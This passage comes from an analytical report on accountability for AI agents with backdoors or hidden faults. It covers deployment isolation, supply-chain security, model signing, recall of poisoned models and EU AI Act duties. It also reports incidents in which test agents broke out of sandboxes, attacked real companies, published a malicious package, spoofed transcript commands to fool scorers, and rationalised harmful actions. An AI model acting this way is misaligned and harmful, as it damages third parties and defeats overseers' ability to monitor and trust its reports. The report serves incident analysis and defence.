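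Deployers can set such limits without knowing whether a backdoor exists, but many don't. Matsuoka cites a study of OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in which isolating the agent stopped the full attack in every test. None of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had isolation turned on. But OpenClaw leaves it off by default, so its makers share some of the blame.

The harness affects what a model tries to do as well as what it can reach. After its agents broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Making the deployer responsible is also practical, because a customer whose records leaked would not have to wait for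 someone to trace the fault.

The reply is that the deployer relied on tests that could not reveal the fault when it granted the access. Backdoored agents can match clean ones on benchmarks, and the firm in Version A cannot test the weights at all. A warehouse that loads a shelf to its rated weight is not careless if the shelf has a hidden crack. The firm would not have given the model its passwords if it had known about the backdoor, so the hidden fault also helps explain why the agent had them.

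Strict confinement also makes an agent less useful. Matsuoka describes CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from controlling an agent's actions. It completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test with its security property in place. OpenAI's hundredfold figure also supports the deployer's case. The provider is in a good position to learn which instructions keep its model within bounds, whereas a firm that writes its own harness would have to discover them.

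The reply is convincing only for access that the agent's job required. An agent that fixes code does not need the customer database, and a firm that connects the two should be responsible for any damage that results, even if a backdoor caused it. But an agent that restarts live servers needs access to them, so if a hidden flaw makes it shut them all down, the deployer's choice of permissions doesn't show who was at fault.

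### Anthropic's tests: an open network and a biased model

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environment. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and three models broke into the systems of three real organisations:

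- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

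When Anthropic published this account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the attack. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On that reading, the models had acted on a false description of their surroundings, and the fault lay with whoever set up the network.

In September, Anthropic changed its diagnosis and attributed the behaviour to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

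The new diagnosis came partly from replays, in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation looks more like a justification for the attack than its cause.

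Both the network and the model contributed. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environment had been sealed as intended. But in a simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The simulated environment was the same, so the difference came from the models. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, and the simulation may not predict behaviour on real systems.

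Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in another incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. An accidentally open network therefore cannot explain that incident.

Anthropic then tried to trace the biased reasoning through its training data and past models, as far back as the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause. The behaviour appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common during training. More alignment training reduced it, which may explain why the newer models do better. Anthropic could identify a fault in the model but not its origin, even though it had made the model and held the training records.

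The first search also missed an incident in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. Anthropic discovered it in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other cases of similar severity.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran without the usual safeguards in an isolated network, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, collected exposed credentials, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code in 41 worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July.

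Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about different activity led OpenAI to investigate its test agents, and it found Hugging Face credentials among their stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. The companies did not link OpenAI's agents to the intrusion until 20 July, when they compared these records.

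OpenAI traced the break-in to causes at several stages, including training. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Training rewarded this as a success. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the break-in.

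Other causes lay in the test and its supervision. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to the agents' activity in Artifactory, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

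The same break-in can count as a training fault, a badly designed test, a flaw in another company's software, or a failure to act on a warning. Each description is accurate, but they place the fault with different people. OpenAI was responsible for the training and supervision, JFrog made the software, Artifactory, and outside researchers wrote the test, ExploitGym.

### What a layer-by-layer analysis adds

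*MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (Huang, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, applies the seven layers of the MAESTRO threat model to both companies' incidents. All seven layers were involved in both, so a list of affected layers could not distinguish the incidents, let alone show who was responsible.

Huang's more useful finding is about mismatches between layers, which caused the danger in Anthropic's tests. The prompt ruled out internet access, but the network allowed it. Someone who checked only one of them would have found either a routine configuration error in the network or an inaccurate sentence in the prompt. Huang proposes generating both the prompt and the firewall rules from one file so that they cannot conflict. Somebody would have to own that file, which is harder to arrange when one company writes the prompts and another runs the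 machines.

Huang concluded that Anthropic's incidents were an operations failure and OpenAI's an alignment failure. Later evidence weakened the contrast. Huang's analysis, published on 13 August, accepted Anthropic's July diagnosis, which Anthropic revised the following month. Huang also wrote that OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. Two weeks later, outside investigators reported that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI's report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, so even people with access to the transcripts disagree about what the agents were trying to do.

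### An outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

The outside findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the improvised board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

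METR's access had limits that matter for tracing a fault. OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident, so METR could not run it to see whether the behaviour recurred. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the marked redactions.

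The records were not fully reliable. Some agents had found a way to show one command in the transcript while running another, to fool the automated scorer. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST". METR found such spoofing in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

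OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

METR also had too much text to read, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out deliberate deception. METR first worked from about 285 selected transcripts, then revised and expanded its account after OpenAI provided a much larger set.

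### Why these were the easy cases

Anthropic and OpenAI each ran or commissioned the tests of their own models. Each had the weights, training records, transcripts and staff who knew the systems. They could replay incidents and search old training runs without asking a customer or supplier for permission. Even so, Anthropic changed its diagnosis within two months, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish what its agents had done.

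An ordinary deployment divides these records between companies. The table shows who would probably hold them in each version of the coding agent.

| Record | What it could show | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the weights | Whether the behaviour recurs in a replay | Provider | Firm |
| Training data, rewards and earlier snapshots | How a fault entered the weights | Provider | Original developer and fine-tuner, each for its own training |
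| The model's written reasoning | How the model justified the action | Provider, which may show customers only part | Firm |
| Full prompts, tool calls and results | Whether the agent had read an injected instruction | Firm; the provider also handles the text sent to and from the model | Firm |
| Memory, plug-ins and harness settings on the day | Whether someone had planted an instruction there | Firm | Firm |
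| Server and network logs | What happened, independently of the agent's account | Firm and its cloud host | Firm and its cloud host |
| Logs at the destination | Where the data went | Outsiders | Outsiders |

According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough outside investigation would require running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts or environments, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators could also remove parts of the training data and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. In Version A, the firm could offer its own logs, settings and staff, but investigators would depend on the provider for almost everything else.

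The model's reasoning is an especially awkward record to share because providers treat it as commercially sensitive. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts. The reasoning can also mislead readers. Anthropic found in tests that monitors reviewing a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

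Matsuoka recommends that deployers log model versions, prompts, proposed actions, permission decisions, network destinations and results in storage that the agent cannot alter. After an incident, the deployer should also record digital fingerprints of the model, plug-ins, memory and settings before starting repairs, because wiping the agent's memory to stop a leak may destroy the only evidence of a planted instruction.

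A firm that keeps good logs may still have no record of the crucial event. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. They hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so, as Matsuoka points out, it might not appear in the logs of the victim's browser or company network. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, but an agent that runs on its provider's servers can still take actions that the customer's logs don't record.

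An investigator may also need the provider's permission to analyse the evidence. Huang reports that Hugging Face's defenders lost time because commercial models refused to process real attack commands. METR met similar refusals until OpenAI switched off the filters for the investigation. A small firm examining its own incident might have to use an open-weight model instead.

### Does anyone have to keep or share the records?

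Both companies opened their records to METR by agreement. Anthropic's terms are broader. They run for an initial eight weeks, cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allow employees to share confidential information. OpenAI extended METR's access twice when the first data proved inadequate. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced its drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. American air-crash investigators, by contrast, have the legal power to demand records from a manufacturer.

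Matsuoka's logging rules are recommendations, which a firm or provider can ignore. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach. A court can order the parties to a lawsuit to hand over the records they have, but it cannot restore a memory store that the firm wiped or a log that the provider deleted on schedule.

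In Version A, the firm can try to agree with its provider before anything goes wrong on how long to keep each model version and who is allowed to replay an incident. In Version B, the firm has nobody obvious to ask, and the fine-tuner may have deleted its training examples the day it uploaded the model.

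## What can software supply-chain security teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Software companies have faced a similar problem for years, because most programs contain parts that outsiders wrote, and a fault in one part can harm thousands of firms that never dealt with its author. The industry has developed ways to record which parts a product contains, where they came from and how to replace a bad one. AI companies are now applying these methods to models. The methods work well against tampering with a model file by outsiders, but badly against behaviour that the model learned in training.

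### SolarWinds, Log4Shell and XZ Utils

SolarWinds sells a program called Orion that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence got into the system that compiled Orion and made it add a backdoor during each build. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a routine update. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Customers' computers found the signature valid because the update did come from SolarWinds, but a signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the supplier signed. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers went on to break into about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies.

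Log4Shell was an accidental flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could type a certain kind of text into a login form, and if Log4j recorded it, Log4j would fetch and run the attacker's code. The maintainers published a first fix in December 2021, almost as soon as the flaw became public. Many firms could not apply it because they didn't know which of their systems contained Log4j, which often came inside a component of another component. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

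XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent in useful improvements for about two years and became a maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could give its owner control of a machine through the remote-login program. The backdoor ran only commands signed with the owner's secret key, so nobody else could have triggered it by testing. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. The attacker was a trusted maintainer who had not broken into the project or impersonated anyone on it.

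### Four remedies for software

The remedy for Log4Shell is a component inventory, usually called a software bill of materials or SBOM. The supplier's build tools generate a machine-searchable list of the product's components. Under American guidance from 2021, the list should include each component's supplier, name, version, identifiers and dependencies. Smith (2026), in *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced that guidance in July 2026. A customer with such lists could have searched them for Log4j in minutes. But the lists would not have revealed the compromises of Orion or XZ, because the names and versions on them would have been correct.

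Signed build provenance covers the stage before the supplier's signature. The service that compiles a program records the source code, the build instructions and a digital fingerprint of the finished file, then signs that record. The customer checks that the fingerprint matches the file and that the source is the expected one. For some programs, a second party can also compile the same source and check whether the result is identical. This check would have had a good chance of exposing the SolarWinds attack, because Orion's stored source code was clean. It would have done less against the XZ backdoor. Part of that backdoor was missing from the public source code, so a comparison would have revealed it, but Jia Tan had put the rest in the project's own test files.

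In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the supplier privately, and the supplier confirms it and prepares a fix. The flaw receives a number in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The supplier then publishes the number, the affected versions and the fix together, and customers check their inventories for those versions. The list depends on US government money, which almost ran out in April 2025. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill.

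The last step is patching, where the customer installs the fixed version. No large organisation can install every fix at once. A June 2026 CISA directive therefore requires US civilian agencies to repair flaws on deadlines that depend on the risk, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026).

All of this assumes that a fault is in an identifiable component, which someone can replace without changing the rest of the product.

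### What the law asks of software suppliers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns much of this practice into a duty for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Under its timetable, the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even for products sold earlier. A manufacturer that learns of an attacker actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities

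- an early warning within 24 hours,
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, and
- a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. From then, it must keep a component inventory, exercise "due diligence" over parts that others wrote, including free ones, and handle flaws for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. If it finds a flaw in someone else's component, it must tell whoever maintains that component and fix the problem in its own product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

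For ordinary software, this comes close to giving the risk an owner. The manufacturer has the duty and stands to lose money. It can also examine, patch or replace a component, even if a stranger wrote it.

The act fits models less well. A company that sold the Version B agent as a product would have to vet the downloaded weights as a component, but it is unclear what vetting would be adequate when tests of behaviour can miss a backdoor. The fine-tuner probably has no duties under the act if it gave the model away outside any commercial activity. The firm in the running example uses its agent only internally, so it is not the agent's manufacturer. In Version A, the model is a service on another company's machines. The act covers remote processing when the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design, and a general-purpose model from an outside provider fits that description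 poorly. The duty to report exploited flaws also presupposes an attacker, and there is none when an agent deletes failing tests because training rewarded doing so. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for models.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. A Biden-era rule barred federal agencies from using certain software until they had obtained a standard form in which the producer attested to its own secure development practices (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Vought, the director of the White House budget office, cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling it "unproven and burdensome". The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules (Crowell, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

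Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may ask for the form, or add a contract clause entitling them to a current SBOM on request, but no government-wide rule requires either. For cloud services, Vought tells agencies that use such a clause to ask for an inventory of what is running in production. Such an inventory would be useful for a closed model too, because the provider can change the model between requests.

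### What a signature on a model proves

Signing a model works much like signing a program. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of every file and signs a list of the fingerprints. Whoever downloads the model recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature. If anyone changes even one weight after signing, the check fails. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

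Checking a model's signature stops a realistic attack. In 2023, Mithril Security, which was developing a provenance product, altered the open-weight model GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It uploaded the altered model to the model hub Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the real developer. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. If EleutherAI had signed its models, anyone who checked for its signature would have rejected the copy.

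Suppose the fine-tuner in Version B plants a backdoor and then signs the model. The fingerprints match and the key belongs to the fine-tuner, so the check passes, as it would have for XZ. It also passes if the fine-tuner is honest but unknowingly trained on poisoned examples. That case resembles SolarWinds, where the supplier signed software containing a fault that someone else had introduced. The signature shows who published the weights and that nobody has changed them since, but not how the model behaves.

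A signature is still useful after an incident, because the fine-tuner cannot easily deny publishing the file and other firms can look up everything else signed with the same key. It helps more when the key belongs to a known company, which has a reputation to lose, than when it belongs to an anonymous account, whose owner can quickly create another.

In Version A, the firm has nothing to check because it never receives the weights. It names a model in its request and has to trust that the provider used that model.

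### Provenance, inventories and model cards

A training service could also sign a provenance record stating that a particular script ran on particular datasets and produced these weights. That would make it harder for an intruder to swap the weights between training and release. But even with an accurate record, the model could have a backdoor if the datasets contained the few hundred poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their attack.

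Outsiders also have no practical way to verify the record. A second party can often recompile a program in minutes or hours and compare the two files. To check a large model the same way, they would have to repeat the full training run, which costs many millions of dollars. Even then, the weights would probably differ slightly, because parallel processors add numbers in varying order and the rounding errors accumulate. An auditor could not tell from that difference alone whether anyone had cheated.

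Inventories are more promising for models, mainly because they can name the original model. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main SBOM formats, now have fields for models and datasets. In Version B, a full inventory would list the original model, the fine-tuner's examples and any teacher model that wrote them. If someone announces a backdoor in the original model, the firm can see at once that its own version may have inherited it, just as it could have looked up Log4j in a software inventory.

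Dataset entries are much less useful. An entry such as "web pages collected in 2025" does not show which pages were poisoned. If a provider stored a fingerprint of every document, it could search for a page later identified as malicious. A firm that finds Log4j can remove it from its program, but deleting a malicious page from the training data does not change a model that has already learned from it.

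CoSAI says customers should ask model providers for, at minimum, model cards, training-data documents, bias evaluations, attack test results and an SBOM. The list is sensible for procurement, but customers can independently confirm little of it, and the publisher writes the model card itself.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the weights | Who published the files, and that they are unchanged | How the model behaves, and whether the publisher is honest |
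| Signed training provenance | Which code and datasets produced the weights, if the signer is truthful | Whether the datasets were clean |
| Inventory of models and datasets | What the publisher declares it used | Undeclared ingredients, and faults inside declared ones |
| Model card | What the publisher reports having tested | Anything it did not test or chose to omit |
| Entry in a public list of flaws | That someone reported a fault in certain versions | Whether unlisted models are safe |

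### Reporting and repairing a flaw in the weights

Ordinary vulnerability disclosure works for the software around a model. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers extract a company's data by hiding text in an email. Researchers reported it privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and it received a 2025 CVE number, as other software flaws do.

*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI website, observes that AI flaws often fit existing disclosure procedures poorly. One difficulty is reproducing them. Software flaws usually recur under the same conditions, but a backdoor in a model's weights may work only some of the time. If the trigger works on 5% of attempts and the provider tries it 20 times, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that it never works. The provider might then close the report as mistaken. A researcher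 should therefore send the success rate and the exact settings along with the trigger.

Deciding what to publish is also harder. The trigger is the most useful detail for defenders, who can search their logs for it and block it, but attackers could use it too. Other attackers would gain little from a backdoor that sends records to an address only its author controls, whereas anyone who can file a bug report could set off one that deletes a database. The XZ backdoor did not pose this problem because it was useless without its author's key.

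Fixing a model also differs from patching software. A software patch often changes a few lines, and customers can see which ones. Further training changes weights throughout the model, so it can alter how the agent does unrelated work, and the firm has to retest everything the agent does. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* describes recovery techniques as promising but not yet reliable across all models and settings.

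Disclosure does improve the odds of a repair in one respect, because a firm that knows the trigger can test the model before and after trying to clean it. But a good result rules out only that trigger, and the firm should repeat the test after any later training because more training can revive a suppressed backdoor.

### A discovered backdoor in Version A

Matsuoka found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model, so there is no public example of such a recall. But we can still work out who could do what. Suppose a researcher discovers that an odd phrase in a bug report makes the firm's coding model copy customer records to an outside address.

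In Version A, the researcher tells the provider, which can confirm the report by running the phrase through the model. It can then block requests that contain the phrase, move customers to an older version and start work on a repair. All of this happens on the provider's machines and protects every customer at once. Software suppliers can rarely protect all their customers this way, and some firms were still running vulnerable copies of Log4j years after the fix.

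The older version may have learned from the same poisoned pages, so the provider should test it with the phrase before switching customers to it. It should also test any smaller models it trained on the faulty model's output and any versions customers fine-tuned on its platform. If a cloud company hosts copies of the model, that company has to replace them. The provider has no control over models that outsiders trained on the faulty model's answers, and it may not know who those outsiders are.

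Many providers also let customers stay on a dated version so that their agents do not change unexpectedly. A firm that does this keeps the backdoor until the provider retires that version or changes it despite promising not to.

The larger weakness in Version A is that the provider can fix the fault without telling anyone. The firm would then have no reason to search its logs for earlier leaks or to change the passwords its agent may have leaked. CoSAI expects model providers to disclose such flaws, but its framework is voluntary. The firm can also confirm the repair only by trying the phrase, which it can't do unless the provider reveals it.

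### A discovered backdoor in Version B

In Version B, the researcher first has to work out whom to tell, and trying the phrase on the original model helps. If the original model also copies the records, the fault probably arose in the original developer's training, and any model built on it could have the same fault. Otherwise, the fine-tuner is more likely to have introduced it.

Coordinated disclosure would normally mean warning the fine-tuner privately, but the fine-tuner may be the attacker. Freund had the same problem with XZ, so he alerted the security teams of Linux distributors instead of the project's maintainers. For a model, the natural equivalent of a distributor is the hub that hosts it.

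The hub can take the model down or attach a warning, which protects people who have not downloaded it yet. It can't delete the copy on the firm's server, and it may not know that the firm has one. Software registries can't delete packages from customers' machines either, but many firms run tools that regularly compare their installed packages with lists of known flaws. Comparable checks for model weights are not yet routine, so the firm could keep using the model for a year without learning of the recall.

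Derivatives are even harder to trace. Suppose other people have made 40 fine-tuned versions of the model and published three compressed copies of each. Each of these 160 models has its own fingerprint, so a blocklist with the original file's fingerprint would match none of them. The hub could look for models whose publishers name the faulty one as their starting point, though some publishers will have omitted this. It could then test each model it finds with the phrase, which takes fairly little compute once the phrase is known. The test is necessary because later training may have removed the backdoor from some versions and left it in others.

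A proper repair would have to pass down the same chain. If the fault began with the original developer, they could train and release a corrected model. The fine-tuner would then need to repeat its own training on the new weights, and whoever compressed the old version would need to compress the new one. If any of them has lost interest, everyone further down is left with the old model. In software, a maintainer can publish a small fix that others can copy into their own versions, but no established method does this for weights.

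The firm holds the weights, so it can act without waiting for any of them. It can stop the agent the same day, block the phrase in its harness, or fine-tune the model and test it with the phrase. It can also keep a copy of the faulty model as evidence, which it could not do in Version A.

| Step | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the report | Provider | Anyone with the weights and the phrase |
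| Warn deployers | Provider, which knows its customers | Hub, which may not know who downloaded the model |
| Stop the faulty model | Provider, for all customers at once; the firm, for its own agent | Each firm, for its own copy |
| Repair the fault | Provider | Original developer or fine-tuner at the source; the firm can try on its own copy |
| Test the repair | Provider; the firm, if it learns the phrase | Anyone who has the phrase |
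| Find derivatives | Provider, for those on its own platform | Hub, for those whose publishers declared their origin |

Version A is therefore much better for a fast recall, if the provider is willing to carry one out and tells its customers. Version B makes the firm less dependent on anyone's goodwill, but only if the firm hears about the fault.

### When a customer sees the provider's control as the risk

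The fast recall in Version A depends on the provider's power to change a model after customers already rely on it. The Pentagon treated that continuing influence itself as a danger. In March 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that one designation was unlawful retaliation and found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national-security systems. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld a parallel designation under a different law, 2–1. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the department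 cannot keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge read the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage, which would not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

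## What do European rules require of each party?

Two sets of European rules are relevant to hidden faults in a model. Under the AI Act, model makers and the firms that build on their models have duties to regulators, who can fine them. The new Product Liability Directive determines who must compensate people injured by a defective product. These rules put some pressure on the largest providers and protect injured consumers fairly well, but they do little for a firm that loses money because the model it built on was faulty.

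### Who counts as a provider?

The AI Act uses "provider" for two parties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the market under their own name. Someone who develops a system and puts it into service is also a provider, even if only for their own use. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority.

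The firm with the coding agent is therefore probably the provider of an AI system, because it built the agent and put it to work, and also that system's deployer. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model. If the firm had bought a finished agent instead, it would be only a deployer, and the vendor would be the system's provider.

In Version B, where the firm downloaded a fine-tuned model from a public hub, other parties fit these roles badly. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, but the act has no separate role for a fine-tuner. The act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, so a hub that only hosts model weights doesn't obviously qualify. The think-tank study *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI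 Value Chain* (CERRE, 2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the act's fixed roles.

### What model providers must disclose

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
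- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The second duty matters most to the firm in Version A, which uses a closed model on the provider's machines. The documentation must give the firm "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and the provider must keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, and the type and origin of its training data, but not its known faults or the results of security tests.

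A provider that knew about a backdoor and did not disclose it would probably still break the general duty to explain limitations. But the firm has no clear right to see which tests the provider ran, because the full evaluation results go to the authorities. The documentation goes to firms that build AI systems, so a company that only buys a finished agent has no right to it under this article.

In Version B, the firm may get even less documentation. A provider does not have to write the first two sets of documents if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. It must still publish the training summary. The case for this exemption is that open models help research and are already more transparent. Publication does make the architecture transparent, but it does not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

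### Extra duties for the most advanced models

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, even when the model is open. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations in training). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold. These providers must

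- evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

This is the closest the act comes to requiring providers to look for hidden faults. A backdoor in a model that thousands of companies use could plausibly be a systemic risk, but one that leaks a single firm's records probably is not. A provider that looks mainly for EU-wide dangers could miss the second kind.

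Reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities, but not to other customers. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Leaked customer records might qualify as a breach of those duties, but an afternoon of lost sales would not be a serious incident.

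### When does a fine-tuner become a provider?

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the original model's computing power is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models.

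Very few fine-tuners will cross this line. Suppose the original model in Version B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the fine-tuner added 50 million. Training the same model takes computing power roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuner used about 0.0003% of the original amount. It would have needed 100,000 times as many tokens to reach a third.

The amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification is dangerous. Boisvert and colleagues made an agent leak data with 100 poisoned examples. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the test as a case-by-case judgement of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly. A regulator could try to argue that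 a backdoor was such a change, but the Commission presents modifiers below the computing threshold as outside the rules.

The high threshold makes sense because thousands of companies and hobbyists fine-tune models, and most would struggle to document them as a large laboratory does. But the Commission has already solved much of that problem, because a modifier above the threshold only has to document its own changes and new training data. That is the record the firm in Version B most needs, and the fine-tuner could write it with little effort. Under the current rules, the original developer is responsible for the original model and the firm for its agent, but no one counts as the provider of the fine-tuning in between.

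### Cooperation and monitoring for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strongest rules on cooperation apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit, and safety components in critical infrastructure. An agent that writes code and restarts a firm's servers is not normally high-risk, but it could be if it were a safety component of a power grid, for example.

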